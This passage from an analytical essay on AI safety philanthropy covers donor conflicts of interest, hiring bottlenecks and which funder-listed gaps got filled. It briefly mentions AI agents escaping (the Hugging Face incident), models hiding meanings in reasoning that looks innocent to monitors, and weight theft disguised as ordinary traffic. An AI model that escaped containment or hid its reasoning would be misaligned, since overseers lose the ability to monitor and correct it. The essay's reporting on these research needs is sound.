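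Another of Chen's respondents wondered whether this would matter, since money for AI safety would be worth much less if AI stalled. That is partly true, because slower progress would leave more time. But companies would still be running their existing models, perhaps with smaller safety teams, and evaluators would still have to pay their staff. An organization that expanded assuming shares would stay high could close when it was hardest to replace.

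### Money from the companies under scrutiny

Stan describes independent scrutiny of AI as becoming a "derivative" of AI companies' valuations, meaning that critics have more money when the companies do better. *ea as a moloch nobody chose*, an EA Forum essay, raises a related worry about what happens when an AI company's staff become the main funders of the organizations meant to oversee it.

This could change which gaps get attention even if donors never interfered. People who work at an AI company probably know more about technical safety than about other work, and think most highly of the kind their colleagues do. One EA Forum commenter predicted that their money would pay for many technical researchers but not for campaigns for a pause or efforts to raise awareness of the risks in China. Organizations hoping for grants might also learn not to ask for things that would hurt the company.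 If no potential funder wants a task done, it may never be listed as a gap.

The way Anthropic's staff give could have a similar effect. Company matches and tax deductions favour charities, which can do little political work. One employee who had pledged half of their shares to 501(c)(3) charities now thinks this may have been a mistake, because political giving might have been worth more than the match and the deduction. The employee also acknowledged that having money for good causes depend on Anthropic's success was still a source of bias.

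Staff also move between the funders and the companies. Joe Carlsmith led a research team at Open Philanthropy that investigated whether advanced AI would arrive soon and be dangerous. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025), he announced that he was moving to Anthropic to help design Claude's character. He showed the post to both organizations' communications staff before publishing it. A funder's staff may find it harder to support a harsh critic of a company where their former colleagues work, even if nobody asks them to hold back.

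*Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* (Williams, 2026) argues that effective altruism, the movement to do the most good with one's money and career, has grown too close to AI companies and that others should take the lead. Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026) bases its criticism on grant records. Of roughly $840 million in Coefficient grants in 2025, nearly $490 million went to long-term and existential risks, mostly AI, and about $150 million to global health and development. The article argues that much of the AI money supports a small community's own conferences, think tanks and fellowships.

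Jacobin also argues that AI safety can't be neglected when Anthropic is worth $1.5 trillion, but that valuation reflects what investors expect Anthropic to earn from selling AI, not what it spends on safety. Only a small part of its staff worked on technical safety when McAleese counted them. Jacobin's argument is stronger for research that improves a company's products as well as their safety, such as training with human feedback. Companies have strong reason to pay for that research themselves, so a philanthropist who funds it isn't filling a gap.

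The criticism that money circulates among insiders is harder to dismiss. Coefficient funds BlueDot, which makes grants to people in the same field, and Green-Lowe found that funders had hired almost nobody with experience at a traditional foundation. Some of this is unavoidable in a small field, because the people who understand a problem tend to know each other. But it makes agreement among several funders weaker evidence of a gap than it looks, since they may all have heard about the gap from the same few people.

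The record so far doesn't suggest that money from AI pays only for work the AI companies like. Tallinn invested early in Anthropic, but his fund has supported groups that want to restrict AI development. *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Jacobine, 2026) quotes a New York Times report in which Moskovitz says that Anthropic and its rivals should "slow down and stop racing". He and Cari Tuna moved their Anthropic stake into a nonprofit in early 2025 so that they would not profit from it personally. Their spokesman wouldn't name the nonprofit, so outsiders can't tell what the money will support. Anthropic itself backed a political committee that helped the lawmaker who wrote California's AI safety laws, although this is very different from funding a campaign to shut Anthropic down.

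These examples show that some donors will fund work against their own financial interests. They are weak evidence of what thousands of newly rich employees will do, partly because Tallinn and Moskovitz were both worried about AI before they invested in Anthropic.

METR refuses gifts from employees of frontier AI companies. If every evaluator did the same, the largest new source of money could not fund the work where independence matters most, and evaluators would depend even more on Coefficient. A pooled fund might help if donors had no say in its grants and it published its reasons for them. It would still need people to assess the grants, and those who know the field best often used to work at the companies or have friends who work there.

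## What employers, founders and funders report

Most of the evidence about people whom organizations turned away, and about founders who never applied for funding, comes from employers, founders and funders describing what they are short of, because grant databases don't list these people. These sources have disagreed about what is in short supply since at least 2023, and most of them have a stake in the answer.

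### Hobbhahn's case for more organizations

In September 2023, Marius Hobbhahn argued in *There should be more AI safety orgs* that the field should found many more organizations. He said the piece was "certainly biased", since he had launched Apollo Research four months earlier.

His first premise was that capable applicants far outnumbered jobs, by a factor he guessed was between 2 and 20. The lower figure counts people who could contribute meaningfully within a month of being hired, and the higher figure counts people who could do so within six months with decent mentoring. He admitted that he had no solid method. He based the guess on the people he had seen Anthropic, Redwood Research and MATS reject, and on Apollo's first hiring round, in which he thought enough good people had applied to staff a handful of new organizations. He kept the underlying numbers private.

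Hobbhahn also thought existing organizations grew too slowly to absorb these people. The Manhattan Project employed about 130,000 people and the Apollo programme 400,000, while perhaps 100 to 500 worked full-time on alignment. If alignment was as hard as those projects, the field had to grow about a thousandfold. That meant growing tenfold every five years if transformative AI arrived around 2040, or every two years on his shorter forecast. By McAleese's figures, the number of technical staff roughly doubled between 2022 and 2025, whereas the slower rate would have quadrupled it and the faster rate would have multiplied it by about thirty. But Hobbhahn gave no argument that alignment needs as many people as the Apollo programme, and he called this part of the post speculative.

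His last premise was that the field loses little when a start-up fails. Most of the staff would not otherwise have worked on safety, and even if more than half of the start-ups closed, their staff could take their new skills to the organizations that survived. So he wanted funders to offer a "starter package" of $100,000 to $300,000 per person to groups of up to five people, who would spend a year trying to build an organization. Each group would cost at most $1.5 million, about what Open Philanthropy had just given Apollo.

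### Objections and answers

Some people thought the field lacked good research agendas rather than organizations. Hobbhahn replied that people learn to lead research by doing it, and that a new group could spend its first year repeating or extending other people's work. Such a group might well be useful, but it would be adding staff to a subject others already worked on, and wouldn't fill an organizational gap until it found research of its own to do.

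He agreed that mentors were scarce. But he thought many potential mentors had comfortable jobs at AI companies where they mentored few newcomers, and that many fairly junior people would mentor well if they had the chance. His factor of 20 assumes decent mentoring, so if mentors can't be found, the number of people new organizations could use is much closer to the lower figure.

Another worry was that new organizations might speed up AI. Open Philanthropy had made a large early grant to OpenAI, which later became a leading developer. Hobbhahn answered that a group with less than about $50 million couldn't train a model near the frontier, and that funders could back founders with a record of caring about safety. He acknowledged that even safety research can help developers build stronger models, and suggested that groups consult outsiders before publishing it.

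Others argued that a few exceptional researchers do most of the valuable work, so it hardly matters if the rest can't find jobs. Hobbhahn pointed out that nobody knows in advance who the exceptional people will be, and that they get more done with a team.

In the comments on Hobbhahn's post, Ben West suggested that most people who could found an organization could also be managers at an existing one, and would probably do more good there. Large organizations usually add more staff than small ones. Hobbhahn thought the better choice depended on whether existing organizations were hiring quickly and would let the new manager pursue a different agenda. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the post had shared West's view until they talked to people at several organizations and learned that larger teams were harder to manage and slower to change direction than expected. Another commenter preferred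 new teams to stay under the control of established organizations, partly to reduce leaks of dangerous findings.

West's objection is a good one for research that somebody already does, but it is much weaker for a task that nobody does, because the would-be founder has no existing organization to join.

One reader's experience supports both sides. An engineer who had led a machine learning team described being rejected by alignment organizations for a year and a half, and wanted to start an alignment organization. The engineer later added that the post had led to a good job. The existing organizations had therefore overlooked at least one capable person, but that person didn't need a new organization to find a good job.

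### The funder's reply

Ajeya Cotra, who handled technical safety grants at Open Philanthropy, answered five days later. She wanted to fund more work, including some new organizations, but warned that readers who started one might not easily get money from her. She was the only person there who focused on technical research grants, and had put off open calls because she couldn't have kept up with the applications.

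Cotra's other reason would have applied even with a larger staff. She set a higher bar for paying someone to start an organization than for paying the same person to do a doctorate or change careers, because in Open Philanthropy's experience new organizations often brought complications that other grants did not, especially when their founders were young. She didn't say what the complications were, and said her team hadn't had time to form a clear policy. Hobbhahn had assumed that little more than an organization's budget is lost when it fails, but Cotra's experience suggests that there may be other problems for the funder too.

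Linch, a manager at the Long-Term Future Fund, expected the fund to prioritize independent researchers and existing grantees over most new organizations, even if its donations doubled. Thomas Kwa had heard that a lack of money was keeping the Center for AI Safety from hiring and limiting FAR to hiring one research engineer. Kwa later became less sure that this showed a general shortage of funding.

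By December 2025 the largest funder had become more willing to fund new projects, and Muehlhauser was appealing for founders in *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects*. If reluctant funders had been the main obstacle in 2023, this change should have brought in more founders. But Hobbhahn was mostly thinking of research groups, which his rejected applicants could have staffed, and many of the projects on Muehlhauser's list required other skills.

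### The MATS interviews

In late 2025 MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. They came from AI companies, nonprofits, think tanks and government bodies, and most worked on technical safety. John Teichman conducted all the interviews and calls his write-up a synthesis of impressions rather than a quantitative study.

Organizations told Teichman that they couldn't take on many promising junior researchers because they had too few senior ones to supervise them. Even with funding, a senior researcher can mentor only so many people before the quality of the work falls. Employers therefore look for people who need almost no supervision. They most trust their own experience of working with a candidate or the word of a colleague whose judgement they know. Some large organizations had supervisors available but couldn't hire because of internal headcount limits.

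Hiring managers told BlueDot Impact that they wanted people who could lead work independently from the start, according to *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs*. *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams* (2024), which MATS based on 31 earlier interviews, suggests that this need appears as groups grow. MATS found that groups with fewer than ten staff most wanted people to run experiments quickly on an existing agenda. Groups of 10 to 30 had a greater need for "amplifiers", who manage projects and help other people do research.

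The people Teichman interviewed thought AI tools were raising the standard for newcomers rather than easing the shortage by doing some of the junior work. Experienced engineers notice when an AI system has designed a program badly and tell it what to fix, while junior engineers more often accept the result, which somebody has to rewrite later. Organizations expected to need fewer people for junior technical work within two to five years, and more people with good judgement about what to research. MATS hadn't formally checked how well the predictions in the 2024 report had held up, according to a reply to a reader who asked.

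The interviews led to six recommendations for training programmes:

- Observe candidates for longer, since three months is often too short to tell who can work without close supervision.
- Offer four-week work trials, which would let employers screen four or five times as many people.
- Have mentors fill in a standard evaluation of each fellow.
- Let fellows practise on large shared codebases like those at AI companies.
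- Place policy fellows in congressional offices, agencies or think tanks.
- Teach fellows more about the field as a whole, including forecasting and the economics of computing power.

The first two work against each other, as Teichman acknowledges. All six would help employers choose juniors or help juniors prepare, but none would quickly produce more supervisors. This is partly because MATS had asked how programmes like its own could prepare people better.

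### Rejected applicants and empty posts

An organization can reject capable people and still be unable to fill its jobs, so applicants who report a shortage of jobs and employers who report a shortage of people can both be right. Suppose an organization has ten senior researchers who can each supervise three juniors. If 300 capable juniors apply for the 30 places, it turns away 270 of them. It also wants two more senior researchers, but none of the 300 can supervise anyone yet, so both posts stay empty. If it could fill them, it could also hire six more juniors.

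If one junior in ten becomes able to supervise each year, the organization will have 13 senior researchers and room for 39 juniors after a year. It will have promoted three of its 30 juniors, so it can hire 12 more. Even with this fast growth, 540 people will be competing for those 12 places if the number of applicants rises by 80 percent. If AI tools mean that each senior researcher wants only two juniors, the original 30 junior places shrink to 20, and the organization trains two new supervisors a year instead of three. Automation could therefore worsen the shortage of senior staff a few years later.

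Founding another organization doesn't necessarily add places. If two of the field's ten senior researchers leave to start one, the field still has ten supervisors, but two of them now spend much of their time raising money. A new organization adds places if it attracts supervisors from outside the field, or if its junior staff learn to supervise sooner because nobody else is there to do it. Hobbhahn was counting on both. His own case fits, since he came to Apollo from a doctorate, but similar groups that failed would be much harder to find.

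The 80 percent figure comes from *AI safety undervalues founders* (2025), in which Ryan Kidd reported that applications to be a MATS fellow were growing 1.8-fold a year. Applications from mentors were growing 2.2-fold, and the number of researchers getting jobs only 1.25-fold. Mentors can still be scarce despite this growth, because supervising a fellow for ten weeks is a much smaller commitment than managing an employee, and MATS rejects most of the mentors who apply.

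### Experienced people who can't get in

Some of the missing senior people may already be applying. *New talent is coming to AI safety* (2026) draws on interviews with 18 professionals trying to enter the field, who had an average of 15 years' experience, and seven leaders and recruiters on the hiring side. One organization received 670 applications for one post. A hiring manager routinely saw at least 20 people per round who looked qualified to advance immediately. Even so, interviewees described jobs that stayed open for months. One candidate went through eight stages in eight months for a job managing a small team.

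Employers had reasons to hire carefully. One found that people with impressive résumés in operations did surprisingly badly in work trials, while someone with a less obvious background excelled. A bad supervisor can also waste the time of several juniors. But in the example above, every month without a supervisor keeps three juniors out of work, and an employer who considers only the risk of a bad hire will wait too long.

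Employers may also misjudge experience from other fields. The people MATS interviewed about governance jobs wanted candidates who had worked in government. Yet a reader of *New talent is coming to AI safety*, who had spent most of a 20-year public health career in government, reported hearing from several people that former government employees were too rigid for AI work. This is one person's account, and the interviews with professionals lean towards people who had struggled, because most came forward after an earlier article about hiring problems.

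Repeated rejections can discourage good candidates from applying. Scott Alexander, for instance, wrote in a reply to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* that he no longer urged suitable friends to answer appeals like it.

### What job adverts add

Job adverts show what employers want without relying on anyone's memory of a hiring round. *What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI* (2026) analysed three years of AI safety and security postings on the 80,000 Hours job board. Employers asked for research skills in 43 percent of all postings and management skills in 14 percent. In the 349 postings for leadership roles, they asked for management skills in 52 percent and research skills in under 9 percent. Most of the field's training programmes produce researchers, so this is decent evidence of a mismatch between training and hiring needs.

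The figures from job adverts probably miss many senior jobs, which organizations often fill privately. They also show what employers asked for, but not how long hiring took. Adverts are much better evidence of staffing gaps than of missing organizations, because only existing organizations post them.

By May 2026, the public evidence was best for technical research. Fellowships expected to turn out 2,000 to 2,500 people that year, while employers struggled to find research managers. There was much less evidence on policy jobs, and the fullest public account of what policy employers wanted was three years old. There was hardly any systematic evidence on founders. Nobody had published good figures on how many AI safety organizations start each year or how many survive, and no incubator had said publicly whether it was short of promising founders.

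### How far to trust the people involved

Nearly everyone who has published on these shortages would benefit if others accepted their claims. MATS trains researchers and depends on donations. Its leader, Kidd, declared a conflict of interest when he argued that the field should give more status to people who found and build organizations. BlueDot's article on hiring needs ends by recommending BlueDot's own course.

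Employers report reliably on what they did, such as whom they rejected and how long a post stayed open. Their explanations are less reliable. An employer who says that no qualified person applied may have set the requirements too high. Employers' predictions about what would happen if the field changed are less reliable still, because they haven't seen it happen.

These reports are more convincing when they go against the interests of the organization making them. MATS runs short fellowships for mostly junior researchers, yet it reported that employers expect to need fewer junior technical staff and often find three months too short to judge a candidate. The agreement between MATS and BlueDot is weaker evidence, since both may have spoken to some of the same employers.

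### Where founders might come from

Hobbhahn suspected in 2023 that few people could both build an organization and direct its research. Kidd later suggested that founders are scarce because the people who worry most about AI tend to be sceptical and cautious, which suits research better than starting organizations, and because the field often gives researchers more status and pay.

Asya, of Coefficient Giving's capacity-building team, is more optimistic about the supply. Asya thinks many recent hires at places such as Apollo, METR, GovAI and the UK AI Security Institute could found field-building organizations or join them early, and would do more good that way. Buck Shlegeris, who leads Redwood Research, was less sure and told Asya, "I don't know how many of them have that capability." Even if Asya is right, an organization that loses one of these people may lose a supervisor as well as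 an employee.

Hobbhahn told Asya that MATS, where he found his first colleagues, and a personal grant had both helped him. The grant removed his worry about whether safety work was financially responsible. People in the Bay Area also encouraged him to try starting Apollo even though he might fail. A list of wanted projects doesn't give a would-be founder colleagues, money or encouragement.

Kairos has raised $50 million to build talent infrastructure and is hiring for ten roles, some of them in incubation. It will compete with other organizations for the same experienced generalists.

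Muehlhauser also calls founders a bottleneck, but thinks grantmakers can find more of them by spending more time looking. He says much of Coefficient's success so far has come from people outside its immediate networks who built large organizations to fill critical gaps. Employers who rely on references from colleagues they trust would probably have missed many of those people.

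## What became of the gaps that funders listed

When a funder publishes a list of projects it wants, it is judging that nobody is doing the work well enough and that a new project could. Either judgment can be wrong, and enough time has passed to check some of them. FTX's Future Fund published project ideas in 2022. Open Philanthropy issued calls for proposals in 2024 and 2025 and, after renaming itself Coefficient Giving, listed more gaps in December 2025 and May 2026.

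### The Future Fund's ideas

The field already had plenty of ideas for missing projects in 2022. The Future Fund opened that February with a long list of project ideas and a plan to give away at least $100 million by the end of the year. It also ran a competition for more ideas, which drew close to 1,000 submissions, but its staff found that they already knew most of the ideas they liked.

Three of the six winning ideas were about AI. Two of them proposed nearly the same thing, an organization that would supply alignment researchers with high-quality data from people, such as careful judgements of whether a critique of an argument was good. Beth Barnes, who later that year started the project that became METR, proposed one of these. The third idea was for detailed, realistic stories about how the present might lead to a world with advanced AI.

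Two recent graduates spent about half of that summer testing the data idea. In *Why we're not founding a human-data-for-alignment org*, they describe interviewing about 15 alignment researchers, most of whom needed such data for their work. They asked each researcher for concrete facts about their projects, because people often praise an idea in the abstract without needing it themselves.

Some answers were encouraging. Someone at OpenAI estimated that data collection had taken about 60 percent of the team's effort on WebGPT, a model that answered questions by browsing the web. Another researcher's team would have paid about three times its current rate for much better data. But the graduates concluded that most of the trouble came from working with people, who are slower and messier than code, and that a new supplier couldn't change that. A company called Surge AI already offered a good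 service and was improving it. The graduates dropped the idea, and the fund removed it from its list.

Barnes knew the problem well and the fund was ready to pay, but the field didn't need the organization. Two people took half a summer to find this out. Few of the gaps on later lists have had a similar public test.

The other ideas had mixed results. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published AI 2027, a widely read story of the kind the fund wanted, though probably not because of the fund's list. The fund also gave a $1,000 honourable mention to a proposal for supporting whistleblowers at AI developers. By 2025 the AI Whistleblower Initiative was doing this work with five people.

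The fund's list was less successful at attracting founders. The fund hoped that technology entrepreneurs from outside the field would start projects if it explained what it wanted and made applying quick. It received over 1,700 applications and funded 69, or 4 percent. Most of the applications it found interesting came from people who already worked on these problems or belonged to the effective altruism community. In its June 2022 update, the fund called this result "worse than expected" and estimated that its staff could produce more than twice as much value per hour on other work. It planned to recruit founders directly instead, but FTX collapsed five months later. Coefficient Giving took up the same plan on a much larger scale about three years after the collapse.

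### Ten gaps from the newer lists

Open Philanthropy's *Request for proposals* on AI governance, issued in July 2024, gave examples of projects the funder might support, including an incident database, a website tracking AI companies' safety commitments, and rewards for people who find security flaws. Its *Request for Proposals* (2025) for technical research offered about $40 million across 21 subjects. Open Philanthropy's staff warned that they had favoured subjects they knew and that the list was not a ranking of what mattered most.

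Luke Muehlhauser published another list of gaps in December 2025, in *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects*. He added to it in May 2026 while appealing for more grantmakers. The additions were a credible scorecard for AI companies, better monitoring of the reasoning that models write out before they answer, and more specialized auditors.

The table covers ten of these items. Some projects may exist without having announced themselves, so the verdicts can only reflect the public record.

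| Wanted | Listed | Founded or funded by December 2026 | Does the need still stand? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy work in neglected countries | Dec 2025 | $10 million call from Astralis and Macroscopic; ControlAI's work in Canada | Yes. The call's applicants may still be waiting for decisions, and all the countries it names are rich |
| Better model specifications | Dec 2025 | No new group in Coefficient's September 2026 update | Probably. Muehlhauser still wanted staff to develop a strategy for this area in May |
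| Security of AI systems | 2024, Dec 2025 | M3, a fellowship for senior security professionals | Probably. Coefficient's update names no security project, but companies may have built tools in secret |
| Detection of dangerous AI behaviour in use | Dec 2025 | Apollo's Watcher; AI companies' own monitoring | Partly. Companies watch their own agents, but outsiders see little |
| De-escalation channels | Dec 2025 | A proposal for the US and China to warn each other of accidents | Yes. TechSpot described a proposal, not a working channel |
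| Incident reporting | 2024, Dec 2025 | State reporting laws; one investigation by METR and Redwood staff | Yes. No permanent body investigates incidents |
| Treaty verification | Dec 2025, May 2026 | Pilots and products from Amodo and Lucid | Yes. Perrigo found only a small group of engineers in August 2026 |
| Company scorecards | 2024 (a website on commitments), May 2026 | The Future of Life Institute's index, first published in December 2024 | Unclear. A scorecard exists, but Muehlhauser still wanted a highly credible one in May 2026 |
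| Monitoring of written reasoning | 2025 (research), May 2026 | A large grant to Redwood for its research in general | Probably. Muehlhauser listed it a year after the research call |
| Specialized auditors | 2024 (audit policy), May 2026 | Six-person teams from METR and Apollo; agreements with SecureBio, Transluce and others | Partly. Six companies are all due to hire auditors by 31 December |

None of the ten needs has clearly gone away, but this is a harsh test of whether the field fills its gaps. Coefficient lists what its grantmakers still want to fund, so its May 2026 list would have left out any need that someone had already met well. Seven months is also a short time to find a founder, hire a team and produce something.

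The two gaps with the most progress, auditors and detection, had help from sources other than philanthropy. Detection advanced partly because AI companies wanted to monitor their own agents, and the White House accord led six of them to accept a deadline for hiring an auditor.

In the 2024 governance call, Open Philanthropy also suggested a publication about AI governance and safety. This idea, which isn't in the table, has done much better. Tani (2026), in *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism*, reported that the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism would give $10 million by the end of 2027 to support coverage of AI, including grants to newsrooms. Newsrooms already have editors, readers and a way of publishing, so a grant can quickly pay for more reporting. Most of the ten gaps have no comparable institution ready to use new funding.

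### Incident reporting

At a minimum, an incident system has to collect reports, make sure companies submit them, and investigate the serious cases. The field has made some progress on the first two.

The AI Incident Database has collected public reports of harm from AI since 2020. It relies mainly on news articles, so it leaves out most of what companies keep to themselves, especially near misses. In aviation, NASA addresses this problem by running a confidential scheme for pilots and other staff to report dangerous situations. The scheme works partly because NASA doesn't punish anyone. AI has no well-known equivalent, although a nonprofit could probably run one.

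California's law SB 53 goes further than any grantee could. It requires developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office within 15 days. This fills part of the gap, but the public won't see the individual reports, and the state has to rely on the company's account of what happened.

Investigation is the weakest part. The three people who investigated the Hugging Face breach all had other jobs. According to Coefficient Giving, one of them was Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist. Two serious incidents in the same month could easily have been too much for them to handle.

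Coefficient has since recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood. The money will let Redwood expand its research, some of which may make future investigations easier, but the funding doesn't create an investigation service. By December 2026, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had not said whether their planned standards body would investigate incidents as well as set rules for reporting them.

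A nonprofit could train investigators and keep them on call, and it could start from METR's outline of what to ask. But it couldn't enter a company that refused. Filling this gap would therefore take both a new organization, which a donor could fund, and a legal power of entry, which only a government can grant.

### Security

An AI company's most valuable secret is usually its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. In its 2024 governance call, Open Philanthropy invited proposals on protecting weights. By December 2025, Muehlhauser wanted two specific kinds of software.

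The first would let a company use confidential computing for nearly all its work on advanced models, from development to serving customers. Confidential computing uses special hardware to keep data hidden even from someone who controls the machine, so an intruder or a disloyal employee would find it much harder to read the weights. The second was software that would let routers, which direct traffic in and out of a network, detect and block attempts to send the weights out. A large model's weights are a lot of data, so stealing them should cause unusual traffic unless the thief sends them slowly or disguises them as ordinary traffic.

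The need has probably grown since then. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, a model that could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Anyone who stole a model like this would have a powerful tool for stealing more. The Hugging Face incident showed that companies also have to keep their own agents from getting out.

Funders have responded, but on a smaller scale than the problem seems to warrant. Foresight Institute puts security technologies first among the four "underexplored areas" in its *Secure AI Grant*, but it warned applicants that the programme was changing its focus and would fund only a few exceptional projects in its third-quarter round. In May, Muehlhauser said security was one of the areas where his new staff would have to develop a strategy before looking for founders, so Coefficient seems to have known that security mattered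 but not yet exactly what to build.

This is one of the hardest of the ten verdicts to check. A company that had built excellent router software would have good reason not to describe it, since describing it would help attackers. Outsiders can't easily tell whether the work is missing or just secret, so a founder could spend two years building something the companies already have. The 2022 interviews about human data suggest an easy precaution, asking roughly 15 security engineers at AI companies what they use now and what they would pay for.

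### Neglected countries

Muehlhauser's first item was developing and promoting AI policy in important countries that the field had neglected, though he didn't name any. The largest response so far came in autumn 2026, when Astralis Foundation and Macroscopic Ventures offered about $10 million for work on "middle powers", countries other than the US and China that can influence how AI develops.

Astralis argues that these countries have more influence than their lack of leading AI companies suggests. Some make essential parts of the chip supply chain. Others have large markets, capital, skilled officials or a record of bringing rivals together. It points to three precedents: the EU wrote the first binding rules aimed at frontier AI companies, Britain created the first AI safety institute, and Singapore got researchers from the US, China and elsewhere to agree on research priorities.

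The call invited work under five headings: helping governments recognize what is at stake, building leverage, using it to make AI safer, helping the great powers coordinate, and bringing more people into the field. Only some of this is safety work in a narrow sense. A country that gains leverage over the chip supply could demand better safeguards, but it could also demand cheaper access to the best models. The funders are betting that a wider group of democracies would make AI development safer, which is plausible but hard to verify.

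The call also addresses a slightly different question from the one Muehlhauser raised. Its examples are the UK, France, Germany, the Netherlands, Switzerland, Canada, Australia, Japan, South Korea and Singapore, along with blocs such as the EU. The UK is one of the least neglected countries in AI safety. The examples do not include India, Brazil or Indonesia, though Astralis says it will consider other countries.

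The sum is useful but small. If the average grant were $500,000, the call would pay for 20 projects, or two for each country it names. Coefficient committed 35 times that sum to AI safety and security in August 2026 alone. But small sums may achieve more in countries where few people work on the subject. ControlAI had only one organizer in Canada when a cross-party group of MPs went on record about the dangers of superintelligence.

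Applications closed on 23 October, and Astralis expected to make final decisions within eight weeks, so the last applicants might not hear until 18 December. By then, more than a year will have passed since Muehlhauser's list, and the successful applicants will only be starting to hire. Turning a listed gap into a working project can take a long time even when the funder promises fast decisions, as Astralis did.

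The call is also less independent of Coefficient's list than it looks, because one of its two drafters was Julian Hazell, the former Coefficient grantmaker. Even so, both funders may well be right about neglected countries.

### Why the gaps outlast the money

Coefficient committed $352 million to technical safety, security and field-building in August 2026, slightly more than in all of 2025. Other donors are arriving too. The Next Web (2026) reported that the OpenAI Foundation planned to spend at least $1 billion in 2026, though only part of that is for AI safety. IFP, a Washington think tank that collects proposals for AI projects, argues that the value of the new money will depend on good ideas and teams ready to carry them out. Some listed gaps persist mainly for reasons other than a lack of ready teams, which is the usual explanation.

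Security is the clearest case of a gap that lacks a founder. A founder would need to have protected a large company's systems, understand how AI companies train models and want to run a nonprofit or a mission-driven start-up. Few people meet the first two conditions, and many of those who do already have well-paid jobs at AI companies. Coefficient now offers founders competitive salaries, which should help a little.

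The funder's earlier terms may have made this shortage worse. In its 2024 governance call, Open Philanthropy generally discouraged proposals for new organizations with broad aims and preferred to start new grantees at $200,000 to $2 million a year. In its 2025 technical call, it set a higher bar for new research institutes than for other grants. These rules were sensible, since young organizations often fail by trying to do too much. But someone with an expensive plan for a security organization could reasonably have read these calls and decided not to apply, and by December 2025 the funder said it was receiving no promising applications for most of what it wanted. Coefficient launched its public call for founders only in September 2026, with grants that can exceed $200 million, so it is too early to conclude that founders won't respond to better terms.

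Treaty verification has no customer because there is no treaty to verify. *AI safety prizes* suggests that donors could act as the customer for a while by promising to buy a set number of devices that restrict a data centre to running existing models. A company could then raise money and hire engineers, knowing that someone would pay if the devices worked. This suits hardware because a donor can specify exactly what the device must do. It wouldn't create lasting demand, though, and if the donors finished buying before any government wanted a device, the company would have no buyers.

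Such a promise would be much harder to write for a de-escalation channel. Muehlhauser's model was Catalink, a proposed communications system that leaders could trust during a nuclear crisis. If an AI version worked, two governments might avoid a confrontation without anyone else hearing about it. A channel that nobody trusted would leave much the same public record, at least until a crisis came. Coefficient Giving warns would-be founders that they may spend years on an outcome that is "nearly impossible to measure". This discourages founders, who want to know if they are succeeding, and makes it hard for a funder to decide when to stop. The graduates who investigated human data had a similar worry that nonprofits in general could survive in an "undead state" because nobody has to buy what they make.

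Other items depend on access to AI companies, so even a well-qualified and fully funded founder may still need a company's permission to start. A model specification sets out how a developer wants its model to behave. Anyone can write one, and an outside group can try it on a model whose weights are public, but only the developer can train its best model to follow it. Monitoring models' written reasoning has the same problem. Open Philanthropy particularly wanted research on whether models could learn to hide meanings in reasoning that looks innocent to a human reader. To look for this in the most advanced models, researchers need the original reasoning, which companies often withhold from users.

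The difficulty with company scorecards may be the funder itself. The Future of Life Institute has graded AI companies since 2024, but it also campaigns for restrictions on them, so a company with a bad grade can dismiss it as the work of an opponent. Coefficient's main donors were early investors in Anthropic, and some of its former staff work there. Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, has said, "We're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation," according to The Next Web. If a scorecard funded by Coefficient gave Anthropic the best grade, many readers would suspect bias even if the grade was fair. A scorecard might do better with several funders, or with one that has no connection to any AI company.

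Coefficient's limits also affect work in other countries, where many think tanks are wary of an American funder, as Todd noted. Macroscopic, which is Swiss, may be more acceptable to some of them. Staff time was another limit, because until 2026 the same Coefficient team handled both American and international policy. Coefficient then hired Caleb Watney to take over US policy, and Muehlhauser renamed his team "AI Governance & International Policy". If Muehlhauser now has more time for other countries, Coefficient may give more attention to the first item on his list.

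Incident reporting seems to have suffered because companies and the government each had reason to wait for the other. The companies planning a standards body initially wanted federal oversight of it, but the Trump administration couldn't agree on an order. The government has less reason to build its own reporting system if it expects companies to regulate themselves. Companies that expect a federal system have little reason to pay for an independent one, and a company that reports more incidents than its rivals may look more dangerous. Donors could have started a voluntary body in the meantime, but companies would have been just as reluctant to take part. The companies have since gone ahead without the government, so this wait may be ending.

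### Recruited founders

Coefficient responds to most of these problems with active grantmaking. In May 2026 Muehlhauser repeated his claim that this had worked well. He has more information than almost anyone else about whether that is true, and outsiders have very little.

Neither that post nor his earlier one named a recruited founder or an organization that came from the method. Coefficient Giving published more detail in September 2026, including the size of its grant to Resolution ($160 million). It also described an initial $10 million grant to help Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields Medal-winning mathematician, set up an institute that would encourage top mathematicians to work on AI safety. Coefficient approved that grant only 12 days after the first conversation. Both organizations are new, but Coefficient didn't say in the update whether it approached Tsimerman or he approached Coefficient,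 and Resolution's founders have described the organization as their own plan. The update's passage on seeding new organizations gives only one example, Project Tailwind, the public call for founders.

There may be good reasons for saying so little. A founder who needs to seem independent might not want people to know that a funder had the idea, and describing a failed search could embarrass the people involved. Even so, Coefficient could publish totals without naming anyone: how many projects it had scoped, how many people it had approached, how many had agreed, and how many of their organizations were still running two years later. If it approached 50 people and five built something useful, the method might still be worth the staff time, but a potential donor would judge it differently from a method that worked nine times out of ten.

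Recruiting founders also can't fill a gap that nobody at the funder has noticed. EA Funds (2026), which is starting a fund for work on transformative AI, argues for taking applications from anyone at any time because this "finds projects nobody thought to ask for". It expects a meaningful share of its best grants to go to such projects. The Future Fund's experience partly supports this. Its open call brought in few new founders, but it produced some large and interesting proposals that the staff would not otherwise have considered. The early surveys of AI risk by what is now Coefficient Giving would not have led anyone to start METR, either.

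As a third method, the Future Fund gave more than 100 people budgets to spend on projects they found. By June 2022 they had made 168 grants worth about $31 million, and the fund thought it would not otherwise have known about most of them. More than half of these people had made no grants, while a few had spent their whole budgets. The fund planned to review the quality of the grants that October, a month before FTX collapsed. It had also given an honourable mention to a proposal to evaluate past grants, including other funders' grants. Such an evaluation could show how often active grantmaking has worked.

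## Which signs point to a neglected area

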